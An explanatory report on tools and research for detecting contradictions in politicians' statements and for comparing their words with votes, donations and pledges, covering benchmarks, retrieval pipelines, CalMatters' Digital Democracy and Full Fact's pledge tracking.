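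Some systems instead use stance detection, which classifies a speaker as for or against a given target, such as a carbon tax. A change from "for" to "against" is then easy to find. But stance detection is poorly suited to conflicts between factual assertions, such as "combustion engines contribute to global warming" and "sunspots alone cause global warming". It also requires someone to name the target in advance. Sagimbayeva and colleagues imagine a speaker who says that parties should not influence cultural life, and a second statement that a Berlin theatre has staged a play with a party's money. Few people would have listed "party influence on theatre" as a target.

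### The 2025 benchmark

Sagimbayeva and colleagues built a benchmark, a set of examples with agreed answers, to test whether language models can recognise these types. The benchmark contains 698 pairs of statements: 183 surface contradictions, 122 factual inconsistencies, 179 value inconsistencies, 96 consistent pairs and 118 unrelated ones.

The researchers first looked for real cases by searching Google in German for phrases such as "contradicts itself" together with the name of a party, then reading the articles and tracing the original statements. This was slow and turned up few examples. They produced only about 50 pairs of statements by hand and used some 30 of those for instructions and practice rather than for the test. They added about 80 pairs written by language models, after discarding many others that were repetitive or too simple.

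The researchers built most of the pairs from the material of two voting-advice services, which match voters with parties or candidates. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat asks parties whether they agree with statements such as "Businesses should be allowed to extend their Sunday opening hours", and many parties add a comment. Switzerland's Smartvote supplied comments by election candidates. The researchers made consistent pairs by joining a Wahl-O-Mat statement to a comment from a party that supported it, and surface contradictions by joining one to a comment from a party that opposed it. Many of the "contradictions" therefore show a party disagreeing with a proposal, but the test treats both texts as the words of a single speaker.

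Twelve people recruited online judged 350 pairs each, and the researchers discarded the answers of one who seemed inattentive. Every pair received at least five judgments, and the researchers treated the most common label as correct. In about 16% of pairs, or roughly 110, the leading labels tied, so the researchers chose between them at random.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

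alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than random labelling would. With three labels (unrelated, consistent and inconsistent), alpha was 0.507, so annotators disagreed about half as often as chance predicts. With all five labels it was 0.528, but the researchers calculated this figure differently, so it does not show that the finer task was easier. They treated the five labels as steps on a scale, so confusing a surface contradiction with a factual inconsistency counted as a smaller error than confusing it with a consistent pair.

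Annotators also sometimes changed their own answers. The researchers mistakenly showed 190 pairs to the same people more than once. Most of the changes were from one type of inconsistency to another, most often from factual to value.

The researchers gave four models the same written instructions as the annotators: GPT-4 turbo and GPT-3.5 turbo from OpenAI, and a large and a small LLaMA model from Meta. Each model judged every pair five times, and its most frequent answer counted. To compare the best models with people, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

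MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the label "inconsistent", TP is the number of inconsistent pairs that the model flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of other pairs it wrongly flags, and TN the number it correctly leaves unflagged. A perfect model has an MCC of 1, a model that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The MCC is useful here because 69% of the pairs are inconsistent, so a program that called every pair inconsistent would have an F1 score of 0.82, but its MCC would be counted as 0.

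| MCC | Inconsistent (any type) | Surface | Factual | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | 0.619 | 0.328 | 0.183 | 0.174 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.633 | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.278 |
| Individual humans | 0.617 | 0.418 | 0.256 | 0.248 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.786 | 0.675 | 0.573 | 0.591 |

The ceiling estimates how well a new panel of annotators would reproduce the labels. The researchers simulated such a panel by resampling the existing judgments. Nobody could be expected to score 1 on questions where the original annotators disagreed.

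LLaMA 70B's lead over an individual annotator is very small, and the researchers did not report error bars. The two best models were probably about as good as one person at judging whether a pair of statements was inconsistent. Both were well below the ceiling, so a newsroom would probably do better to ask several people about a doubtful pair than to rely on one colleague or one model.

Both models and individual people were much worse at naming the type of inconsistency. Models also overused particular labels. LLaMA 70B found many of the value inconsistencies but applied that label to many other pairs as well, and GPT-3.5 turbo did the same with factual inconsistencies. A newsroom tool that showed the type beside each flag would often show the wrong one.

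### How far the scores apply to current models and real speech

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with newer ones. Other tests suggest that newer models would do better on at least some pairs. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment with 380 sets of statements about the positions of objects on a fictional map, where the statements in each set could not all be true. GPT-4o detected the conflict in 15% of cases, while o4-mini, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, detected it in 99%. These puzzles resemble surface contradictions, where the answer follows from the words. Better logic is less likely to help with value inconsistencies, because people disagree about which values a statement expresses.

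The benchmark's pairs are also tidier than real political speech. They are short, mostly single sentences, and all in English, although much of the source material was not. The researchers removed the names of people, parties and places to reduce bias, so the scores do not show whether a model would judge the same words differently if it knew which party had said them. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark that uses politicians' own posts to study the political stances of language models, lists noise, indirect statements and limited context among the difficulties of working with such posts.

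The statements were also already paired. Doing well on these pairs shows that a model can judge whether two given statements contradict each other, but a journalist with ten years of speeches does not know which two to compare.

### Time, new facts and divided parties

The researchers told models and annotators to assume that the same actor had made both statements on the same day, although this is almost never true of pairs from a real archive. The assumption was meant to simplify the task, since time and context strongly affect whether people see an inconsistency. For example, voters may not see a government as inconsistent if it breaks a spending promise after a pandemic has begun.

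A politician's statements can seem to conflict only because they were made at different times. If a minister said in 2023 that burglaries were falling and says in 2026 that they are rising, both claims may be correct. A program that compares the sentences without their dates will flag an apparent contradiction. The same happens when a statistics office revises a figure and the politician starts using the new one.

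In other cases the change of position is real, but events may explain it, as with the German Greens' move to support arms deliveries after Russia invaded Ukraine. The length of time matters too. *Flip-O-Meter bounces back to life* (Adair, 2011) reported two "Full Flop" ratings from PolitiFact, the American fact-checking site Adair then edited. President Barack Obama received one for deciding to bomb Libya in support of rebels, the opposite of his position on such military action in 2007. Newt Gingrich, a potential Republican candidate, received the other for saying on 7 March that Obama should establish a no-fly zone over Libya and then, once Obama had done so, that it was the wrong thing to do. Obama's change took about four years, during which he became president and a war began in Libya, while Gingrich's took less than a month. The rating measures how far a politician has moved, so readers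 need the dates and events to see how the two cases differ.

Coalition deals can produce real contradictions. A party may campaign against a motorway, then defend it in government because it accepted the motorway in coalition talks in return for a concession on rents. A journalist can fairly ask about the inconsistency, but it does not show that the party lied to voters during the campaign.

Sagimbayeva and colleagues suggest using inconsistency detection to compare a party's regional branches or its members. That could reveal a split, or show that the party tells different audiences different things. However, if one member of parliament supports a wealth tax and another opposes it, software that attributes its members' statements to the party will report an inconsistency even though neither member has contradicted herself.

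*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on workplace rules, uses a stricter definition that helps with some of these cases. It defines two rules as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. A leave policy for lecturers cannot contradict a different one for temporary staff, because no employee is subject to both. Similarly, a promise not to raise taxes before the next election does not conflict with a warning that taxes may have to rise afterwards.

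To assess whether two statements contradict each other, a tool needs a record of when each was made, what office the speaker held, whether she spoke for herself or for a government, and what period or group of people she meant. It can also search the months between the statements for an explanation. If the politician announced and explained her change of mind in a speech, she has not concealed it, and the software can show that speech next to the flagged contradiction. Whether her reasons are good enough is a political judgment for journalists and their readers.

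### From an archive to a list of candidates

A system for detecting contradictions starts with the searchable record of speeches, interviews and posts. It has to keep more of that record than a fact-checking tool does, because the opinions and promises that claim detection discards are some of the most useful sentences for finding changes of position. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (Chausson and Ross, 2026) presents a method closer to what is needed. It uses a language model to extract and catalogue claims, ranging from factual to evaluative, from large collections of tweets, including one about the 2020 US presidential election.

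The system then groups the statements by topic, as Sagimbayeva and colleagues recommend, so that it does not compare a remark about fishing quotas with one about prisons. Topics that are too narrow will separate statements that belong together. If the system files the AfD's manifesto heading under agriculture and its diesel demand only under fuel taxes, it will never compare them. Letting a statement belong to several topics reduces this risk but requires more comparisons.

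Within each topic, the system retrieves the pairs of statements most likely to conflict. This step is difficult. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) tested open-source models on about 4,500 pairs of texts, including political news articles, in which they had marked the conflicting passages with the help of other models. The best model had an F1 score of 87% when asked whether two given passages conflicted, but 49% when it had to find the conflicts in two complete texts. In a separate test, a retrieval program ranked the sentences in one text by their similarity to a sentence in the other. The conflicting sentence ranked first in 37% of cases and among the top five in 80%. These texts were different accounts of the same event or topic, so a politician's remarks from different years and occasions may be harder to match.

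To improve the search for contradictory rules, Sami and colleagues had a language model write a sentence of context for each rule, because "The supervisor shall approve all requests" might refer to holidays, overtime or purchases. In a university's regulations, this raised the share of contradictions for which the conflicting rule was among the 20 nearest results from 74% to 98%. In a local government's policies, it made almost no difference (80% to 81%). A politician's "it has to go up" is just as ambiguous, and a note that she was talking about the police budget would help the search.

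The other improvement was to have the model write a statement contradicting the original, then rank search results higher if they resembled it. For a member of parliament who called for a bigger police budget, the model might write "the police already have enough money", which could help find a speech in which she said something similar. For the local government's policies, this raised the share of contradictions found among the first 20 results from 81% to 88%.

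A model next classifies each remaining pair, and it should be given the surrounding text. Sami and colleagues tested this on the local government's policies, into which they had inserted 100 contradictions. The 1,755 clauses formed over 1.5 million possible pairs. Retrieval reduced these to about 31,000, and a cheap model that kept anything plausible reduced them to 490, which GPT-5.1 then judged. Given only the two clauses, GPT-5.1 found 81 of the inserted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. Given five clauses on either side of each as well, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Many of the earlier false alarms had come from a general rule whose exception was in a neighbouring clause. Politicians also make exceptions in the next sentence, so a pipeline that stores isolated quotations will flag contradictions that the full speech resolves.

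Two simpler designs did worse than GPT-5.1 with context, which had an F1 score of 0.84 on these policies. A conventional natural language inference model scored 0.61. Two other language models, given one whole document at a time and asked for every contradiction in it, found over 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were correct. Pasting a politician's collected speeches into a chatbot and asking where she contradicts herself is the same method, and is likely to produce a long list that is mostly wrong.

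Giving the model search tools did not help either. It used the extra material to explain away real conflicts, and the F1 score fell to 0.69. Search may be more useful for political statements, because an outside event, such as a war or a financial crisis, often explains an apparent contradiction. A reasonable compromise is to judge the two statements from their immediate context first and search for later events only if they look inconsistent.

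The system should then explain each flag by quoting both statements with their dates and links, naming the suspected type of inconsistency and stating any fact needed to connect them. It should also give the best case that there is no conflict. For example, in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used a system called CLAIRE to help build a collection of contradictory facts from Wikipedia. CLAIRE showed reviewers the evidence, an argument that the facts were consistent and an argument that they were not. It also explained technical terms and distinguished people with the same name.

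Finally, a journalist reads both passages in full, listens to the recordings and decides whether to question the politician. Semnani and colleagues found that people are good at judging a conflict once they see it but slow to find the relevant pages. In their test, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with tools of their own choice, such as search engines and chatbots. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary articles.

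### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can overwhelm a newsroom with false alarms, because few of the statement pairs it examines are really inconsistent. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

Suppose a newsroom has 2,000 statements by one politician. Checking each statement against every other means comparing 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs. If the statements divide evenly into 40 topics of 50, comparing only those on the same topic leaves 40 × 50 × 49 / 2 = 49,000 pairs, a reduction of over 97%.

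If 98 of the 49,000 pairs (0.2%) are truly inconsistent and the tool has a recall of 80%, it finds about 78 of them. The number of false flags depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of the other 48,902 pairs that the tool wrongly flags.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78 | 2,445 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 78 | 49 | 62% |

If a journalist needs five minutes to check each flag, checking all the flags would take about 210 hours with the first tool and less than 11 with the second. Yet with the same recall and false-alarm rate, the first tool would have a precision of 97% on the 2025 benchmark, because more than two thirds of the benchmark's pairs are inconsistent.

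The newsroom can cut the number of pairs to at most 10,000 by comparing each statement only with the five most similar ones. If this step keeps 80% of the true inconsistencies, as in Hossain and Karmaker's test, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, precision rises to about 11%, but the tool now finds only 63 of the 98 inconsistencies. The true precision would probably be lower, since the most similar pairs are also the easiest to mistake for contradictions.

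A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is achievable on some kinds of text. Sami and colleagues' system raised five false alarms among about 31,000 retrieved pairs, a rate of less than 0.02%, although the researchers did not count certain flags that involved their planted clauses. However, they tested it on workplace rules, which are written to be precise, unlike much political speech. They also searched the US Department of Defense's personnel policies for contradictions that nobody had planted. The policies contained 2,449 clauses, or about three million possible pairs. The system produced 30 candidates, and the researchers confirmed two.

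Newer models still flag many contradictions that researchers reject. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), Aryal, Saha and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps. Across two versions of the instructions, the models flagged about 120, and the researchers accepted 18. This count is conservative because they treated borderline cases as wrong.

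Defining a contradiction precisely in the instructions raised the share of GPT-5.2's flags that were right from 9% to 26%. One false alarm concerned WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions. A political tool without a clear definition could similarly treat a minister's different figures for England and the whole UK as a contradiction. Of the 18 true contradictions, 15 turned up with only one combination of model and instructions, so a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a politician has been consistent.

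CLAIRE did better on Wikipedia. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts as possibly inconsistent with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and people confirmed 23 of the 44. Many of the contradictions in Semnani and colleagues' wider collection were conflicting numbers, often dates one year apart. Such conflicts are easier to judge than a shift in a politician's tone on immigration.

### Prototypes and newsroom practice

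Journalists have experimented with software that looks for contradictions in a politician's statements, but no newsroom appears to have described using such a tool routinely. The tools in regular use, such as Full Fact's, look for repeated claims.

The closest thing to a newsroom prototype is a program that Iurshina and Nedzvetskaia (2023) built for a hackathon held in autumn 2023 by Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group. The program, described in *Contradictions Finder*, splits news articles in several languages into sentences and stores them as vectors. When a user enters a topic or a statement, the program retrieves related sentences, and a language model checks pairs of sentences for contradictions. The program then displays any contradictions with some of the surrounding text.

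The demonstration covered most of the pipeline, but it used only ten short articles, and the developers published no accuracy figures. They still planned to remove fragments and badly split sentences, keep only factual statements, suggest topics automatically and let users mark false alarms. User feedback would be especially valuable because it would give a newsroom its own record of how often the flags are right. Keeping only factual statements would suit news reports, but in a politician's archive it would discard the promises and opinions in which many reversals occur.

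Journalists were comparing politicians' statements by hand long before language models could help. PolitiFact created its Flip-O-Meter to check accusations that a candidate had changed position. Reporters examine the candidate's statements and voting record, then choose "No Flip", "Half Flip" for a partial change or "Full Flop" for a complete one. PolitiFact says the rating is not a value judgment, since voters often like politicians who can compromise or adapt to their constituents' wishes. The 2025 benchmark has no equivalent of "Half Flip". Its categories describe how two statements conflict, but a tool for journalists would also need to show how far the speaker has moved.

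The Flip-O-Meter usually starts with an accusation, so someone has already found the two statements to compare. This saves reporters the search, but it means they mostly examine politicians whose opponents are looking for reversals. Suitable cases can still be scarce. Adair wrote in April 2011 that the meter had hardly been used that winter because the staff had seen few significant flip-flops.

In Spain, two people ran Maldita Hemeroteca ("hemeroteca" means newspaper archive), a project that published politicians' contradictions. According to its entry for the European Press Prize, it had more than 128,000 Twitter followers, a weekly blog on the news site eldiario.es and a regular slot on a prime-time television programme. Its founders wanted politicians to explain their contradictions and voters to demand consistency. Two people could find enough material to publish regularly, but they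 could not search everything that every politician had said. Software that retrieves pairs of statements that may contradict each other would be most useful for that search.

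## Comparing statements with votes, donations and promises

A tool that checks whether politicians act on what they say needs records of their actions as well as their words. Software can search the text of a speech by meaning, but a voting record lists a member's name, a bill number, a motion, a date and how the member voted, and is of little use until someone connects it to the bill. If a Californian senator says she supports "Alexandra's Law", the software has to identify which senator is speaking, match the nickname to Senate Bill 44 and find which version came to a vote.

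The most developed newsroom system of this kind is Digital Democracy, which covers California's 120 state legislators. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, runs it with engineers from California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), where an earlier version began in 2015. In the slide presentation *Digital Democracy*, Khosmood (2025), the computer scientist who leads the research, calls transcripts on their own "useless". Readers also need to know who is speaking, what that person has said before and who has given them money.

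### What Digital Democracy collects and flags

CalMatters' *About Digital Democracy* describes a database of bills, votes, money, and transcripts of public hearings and floor sessions. Online Journalism Awards' *CalMatters* adds that the database includes six categories of financial giving and each bill's supporters and opponents. Software uses voice, face and words to suggest who is speaking, but people make the final decision. According to JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, a profile by a journalism programme at the London School of Economics, students do most of this checking. Misidentifying a speaker would link the speech to another member's votes and donors.

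An AI tool scans the database and produces "tip sheets", which suggest stories to reporters. *Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet* (Howe, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) describes the prototype. The team had first built a program that wrote short articles, but journalists preferred the underlying material. The prototype instead made a page for each discussion of a bill, with the votes, the bill's text, suggested quotations linked to the video, and the members' top donors. It also looked for unusual events, such as a close vote, a member breaking with their party, an argument with a witness or a long list of witnesses. An "alignment meter" compared a member's votes with the positions that an organisation had formally filed on the same bills.

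The prototype put a member's vote and speech on one page and left the reporter to compare them. None of the triggers in the paper tests whether a member's vote contradicts their speech. The current system uses OpenAI language models to read bills and transcripts, and its tip sheets flag unusual voting patterns and possible conflicts of interest.

CalMatters does not publish the tip sheets. Its chief executive, Neil Chase, compares them to a reporter's notebook, which contains notes rather than facts. Reporters discuss a tip with their editors before pursuing it. Ryan Sabalow, a reporter who uses the database, told trainees in February 2026 that they still need sources who know what happened behind the scenes, according to the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026).

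CalMatters shares its tips and stories with other newsrooms in the state and has trained more than 60 outside reporters. Editor & Publisher, a trade magazine, reports that the system can alert a small newspaper when its local legislators speak or vote on an issue. Howe and colleagues surveyed 193 journalists. Nearly all called legislative coverage important, but only 37% felt they had the resources for it. None of these accounts gives the share of tips that hold up, so outsiders cannot calculate the tool's precision.

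### Bills that die without a "no"

CalMatters (2024) used the database to examine more than a million votes that sitting legislators had cast since 2017. Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time on average, compared with 21% for Republicans. Assembly member Mike Fong had cast more than 6,000 votes without a "no". Democrats rarely vote "no" partly because they have held large majorities in both chambers since 2019, so most votes concern bills by their own colleagues.

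Legislators also avoid voting "no" by not voting at all, which has the same effect on the result. At least 15 bills failed this way in 2023. One was SB 44, which would have required judges to warn convicted fentanyl dealers that they could face a murder charge if they dealt again and someone died. The bill had 22 co-sponsors from both parties but failed in the Senate Public Safety Committee when four Democrats stayed silent during the roll call.

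Assembly bill AB 367 would have lengthened prison sentences for fentanyl dealers. The committee's chair, Reggie Jones-Sawyer, voted "no", then withdrew his vote seconds later because his five Democratic colleagues had already defeated the bill by not voting. CBS News' *Digital Democracy*, a page about its joint investigation with CalMatters, says that the fentanyl bills it followed died without a recorded "no" vote.

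The same page's claim that more than 2,300 bills died "this same way" is probably misleading. A CalMatters headline listed there says that 2,300 bills died without a vote over two years, which would include bills that never reached a roll call. The count of 15 covers only bills that failed in a roll call because too many members withheld their votes.

### What a missing vote means

Digital Democracy takes its voting data from the legislature's website, which shows "NVR" (no vote recorded) whether a member abstained, sat silent or was away. A program that compares speeches with votes therefore needs a rule for handling NVR. Ignoring it will miss the four senators who let SB 44 die, but counting it as "no" will wrongly record members who were in hospital as having voted against a bill.

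A tool that treats missed votes as opposition could be wrong very often. CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting* reports that in 2025 the average Democrat voted "no" fewer than nine times and missed close to 100 votes, out of about 2,200 opportunities. Assembly member Stephanie Nguyen missed 313 and said 75% of these were due to absences. If she is right, the tool would be wrong about 235 of her missed votes.

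Members who are present also have different reasons for not voting. Jasmeet Bains, a Democrat, said she usually doesn't vote when she thinks a bill can still be improved, and sometimes supports it later. Tom Lackey, a Republican, used what he called a "soft no" on a bill about reparations for slavery because he did not want to seem insensitive to Black constituents. The database records both members' non-votes in the same way, although only Lackey's meant opposition.

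Video can help, although it may differ from the official record. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur voted "no" on a bill, AB 1990, in a recorded roll call. After the bill passed, he changed his vote so that the record would list him as not voting. The Assembly allows such changes if they do not alter the outcome. In Jones-Sawyer's case, the video shows that his first vote was consistent with his statement to the committee that the War on Drugs had "decimated" communities. A program that used only the official record would have no vote to compare with that statement.

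The rules also differ between states. CalMatters has been expanding Digital Democracy in Hawaii with the newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat, and Hawaii does not count absent legislators when it tallies votes. A rule for interpreting missing votes in California could therefore give wrong answers in Hawaii.

### When a "no" vote does not contradict a speech

A recorded "no" vote can also mislead. Bill Essayli, then a Republican member of the California Assembly, voted against a large budget bill that contained a provision on fentanyl. The state's Democratic Party then attacked him on a billboard in his own district, which presented the vote as one against victims of fentanyl. Essayli told CalMatters that he supported the provision.

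Software could make the same accusation without any error in its data. Suppose it finds a speech in which a member calls for more help for fentanyl victims. It then finds the member's "no" on a bill whose text mentions fentanyl, and flags a contradiction. The quotation, the vote and the bill number are all correct, but the member was voting on the whole budget. A reporter can settle the matter with these records:

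| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Text of the bill on the day of the vote | Whether the fentanyl clause was in it, and what else was |
| Motion named in the roll call | Whether members were voting on the bill, an amendment or a procedural step |
| Video and transcript of the debate | What reasons the member gave at the time |
| Votes on separate bills or amendments | Whether the member supported the same provision on its own |
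| Attendance and vote-change records | Whether the member was present and later changed the vote |

The debate transcript is especially useful because the explanation CalMatters printed came from Essayli himself, after the billboard went up. If the transcript showed him objecting to the rest of the budget before the vote, that would be stronger evidence.

Budgets often produce such disputes. In June 2026, the California Assembly Speaker's office issued a press release, *Assembly Democrats Vote for Budget that Delivers on Health Care, Food Assistance*, which presented the "no" votes of 19 Republicans as denying Californians the budget's benefits, including $50 million for victims of crime. In the state Senate, Republican Suzette Martinez Valladares opposed the budget partly because she thought it neglected public safety, according to her office's *Valladares votes no on $355 billion budget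 that raises taxes, grows government*. A legislator who had campaigned for crime victims could vote "no" for the same reasons without being inconsistent.

Procedural votes need similar care. Contra Costa News' *Democrat Lawmakers Reject Effort to Hold Fentanyl Traffickers Accountable* (2023) cites a roll call on a motion to advance ACA 12, a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Members who voted against the motion may have opposed the measure or objected to the timing or the procedure, and the roll call does not record their reasons.

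Even a clear vote on a single issue may not reveal what a member thinks. *Mapping the Political Discourse in the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies* (2026) notes that political scientists have found that legislators aim their speeches at voters but often vote according to party discipline. Party leaders can punish members who break ranks. After Bains cast the only Democratic vote against the governor's bill on oil companies' profits in 2023, her party's leaders briefly removed her from a committee. A speech that conflicts with a party-line vote is still worth asking about, but the member may have voted under pressure rather than changed their mind.

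Reporters can also make the opposite mistake and blame individuals for a group's decision. Not every Democrat in the Senate helped to kill SB 44, for example. The bill's author, Tom Umberg, was a Democrat, and senators outside the committee never had the chance to vote on it. Individual members' voting records can also differ widely from their party's average. Anamarie Ávila Farías, a Democrat in the Assembly, voted "no" 41 times in 2025, more than four times the average for her party.

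### Why a donation does not explain a vote

Digital Democracy can show within seconds that a group gave money to a legislator who then voted as the group wanted. Sabalow demonstrated this with a wildfire liability bill that had died in committee. The database showed that committee members had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed the bill. Readers should know about these donations, but the donations do not show that the money changed any votes. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and a member whose constituents work in the oil industry may oppose such a bill without receiving any money.

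An invented example shows how this can mislead. In a chamber of 80 members, half receive money from an industry:

| Members who voted with the industry | Received money | Received none |
|---|---|---|
| Districts with many oil jobs | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Other districts | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All districts | 26 of 40 (65%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

Overall, members who received money were almost twice as likely to vote with the industry. But within each kind of district, they were no more likely to do so than members who received none. The overall gap arose because the industry gave more to members from oil districts, who were more likely to vote its way with or without donations. Even this would not prove that the donations had no influence, because they might have affected which bills came to a vote.

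Chase goes further than such data allow when he says the tool lets reporters state confidently that an action by the state was "funded by money from these interest groups". CBS News is more careful in a story about Democrats who accept oil money and vote against environmental laws, asking whether they are really beholden to the industry. To investigate this, a reporter can check whether the donation came before the vote, how the member voted on similar bills before receiving it, and whether the donor also gave to members who voted the other way. The alignment meter has the same limitation as the donation records, since a member may agree with an organisation without being influenced by it.

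Campaign-finance records are also hard to search correctly. Stanford HAI's *A Trustworthy AI Assistant for Investigative Journalists* describes DataTalk, a chatbot that answers reporters' questions about these records. Its developers needed Derek Willis, a specialist data journalist, to explain which tables the software should search.

### Turning a promise into something measurable

To check a promise, a journalist has to follow events after the politician speaks, sometimes for years. Full Fact has tracked the British government's promises this way since November 2024. Its *Government Tracker FAQs* explains that staff read Labour's 2024 manifesto line by line and found nearly 300 pledges that appeared measurable. They began by tracking the ones Labour had called most important, then added others, including some made after the election.

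Software can help separate firm promises from slogans. *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction*, a 2019 paper, used 22 Australian manifestos in which annotators had rated sentences on a scale of specificity. "We will put our country first" is near the bottom, and a pledge to create 2,000 jobs in Adelaide is higher. A journalist can count jobs, but still has to establish the deadline and whether to include jobs that would have existed anyway.

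Full Fact's staff next work out what a fair-minded voter would have understood by each pledge, when the government was supposed to deliver it, which parts of the UK it covers and how to measure progress. According to JournalismAI's *Full Fact*, they use Google's Gemini model to generate questions that help them explain a pledge to readers who may understand its terms differently. If the wording is unclear, Full Fact asks the government what it meant. But if most voters would have understood a pledge in one clear way, Full Fact uses that meaning even if the government later offers another.

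Labour's promise not to increase National Insurance, a tax on earnings, shows why the wording of a promise matters. The government raised the contributions that employers pay, and critics accused it of breaking the promise. Full Fact's *Our new Government Tracker is live* used the dispute as an example of how unclear definitions can damage trust. Full Fact now rates the pledge "Not kept".

### Finding dated evidence with PledgeTracker

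The next step is to search for evidence of progress. *PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Cambridge researchers built with Full Fact to do this. A user enters the pledge, who made it and when, and the period to search. The software searches Google, writes more specific questions based on what it finds, and searches again. This can find a relevant announcement that never mentions the pledge.

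GPT-4o then extracts events from the articles and works out their dates, converting phrases such as "two days ago" into calendar dates. Finally, it removes events that only provide background. For a pledge to ban trail hunting, it would remove critics' comments about the sport but keep a new bill, which would be progress. A fact-checker examined 1,559 events found for 50 pledges, and only 27% helped to show whether the government was keeping its promise.

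Two Full Fact journalists tested the system on 68 Labour pledges between June and September 2025. They judged 152 of 513 events useful. The system kept about 110 events, of which 84 were useful, giving a precision of 0.76. It wrongly removed the other 68 useful events, so its recall was 0.55 and its F1 score was 0.64. The true recall is probably lower, because the 152 do not include events that the search never found. Both journalists also co-wrote the paper, so an independent test would be more convincing.

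JournalismAI reports that Full Fact and Cambridge raised their model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, but doesn't say exactly what accuracy means here. If it means the share of events sorted correctly, 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every event in the trial would have scored 70%.

Chen and colleagues also compared PledgeTracker with Google Search and with GPT-4o using its own web search. PledgeTracker found 68% of the useful pages identified by the three methods combined, compared with 15% for Google and 2% for GPT-4o, which mostly ignored the date limits. However, the test used only 13 requests, all chosen because PledgeTracker had already found something useful for them. Newer models may also follow date limits better.

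The journalists still found the system helpful. It alerted them to a little-reported High Court ruling on the tax treatment of private schools, and they updated a page that had described the case as ongoing. On the day of the government's 2025 Spending Review, it also found that Great British Energy, a new public company, would share its promised £8.3 billion with a nuclear body. The journalists updated the relevant page and asked the government to clarify.

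Some event descriptions did not match their sources, so the journalists had to open the links. An early version of the tool treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as progress on a national pledge to recruit 6,500.

### Giving a promise a status

After checking the evidence, a Full Fact journalist discusses the pledge with at least two senior colleagues and chooses one of seven statuses. Full Fact's *Government Tracker* covered 95 pledges in November 2026:

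| Status | Pledges |
|---|---|
| Achieved | 24 |
| Appears on track | 17 |
| In progress | 22 |
| Appears off track | 6 |
| Not kept | 6 |
| Unclear or disputed | 5 |
| Wait and see | 11 |
| Under review | 4 |

A tracker with only "kept" and "broken" would misclassify many of these pledges. For example, Labour promised 1.5 million new homes over the parliament. Full Fact rates this pledge "appears off track", meaning the government is likely to miss the target but has not done so yet. It uses "wait and see" for pledges where work has not started or it is too early to assess progress.

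The deadline works differently for a promise not to do something. The government could break its pledge not to raise VAT, the UK's sales tax, on any day, but can't fully keep it until the parliament ends. Full Fact therefore rates it "Appears on track" rather than "Achieved". Full Fact also counts a pledge as broken if the government abandons or alters it before the deadline. For that reason, it already rates the pledge to make digital ID mandatory for right-to-work checks by the end of the parliament as "Not kept". It adds that governments may have good reasons to change a pledge, such as a war or a pandemic.

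A pledge's status describes the government's record rather than one person's. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, Full Fact kept tracking the same pledges because Labour had made them. A reporter who blamed Burnham personally for every broken pledge would ignore who was prime minister when the government broke each one.

Software cannot yet reliably work out when a promise falls due. *SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which programs analysed promises in companies' reports on environmental and social issues. The programs had to find promises, find evidence of action, judge how clearly the evidence supported each promise, and say when someone should check the promise. The best scores in English were 0.82 out of 1 for finding promises and 0.58 for timing. The competition did not cover politicians, and the evidence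 came from the companies' own reports, which would need independent checking, as would a politician's account of her progress.

### Comparing ministers' promises with laws

A Greek study compared promises with the text of laws instead of news reports. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected transcripts of 233 parliamentary sessions from 2025 and found references to 534 laws. They downloaded the 20 most debated and selected three, on labour protection, public contracts and civil protection. For each of the three, they chose three promises from ministers' speeches and asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to look for them in the law.

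The model labelled a promise "Fulfilled" if the law delivered it directly, "Deferred" if delivery depended on a later decree or ministerial decision, and "Contradicted" if exceptions in the law negated it. Of the nine promises, it classified two as fulfilled, five as deferred and two as contradicted. The researchers conclude that Greek laws systematically leave commitments to later decisions, but nine hand-picked promises cannot support such a general claim. No legal expert had checked the model's answers, although the researchers planned a review.

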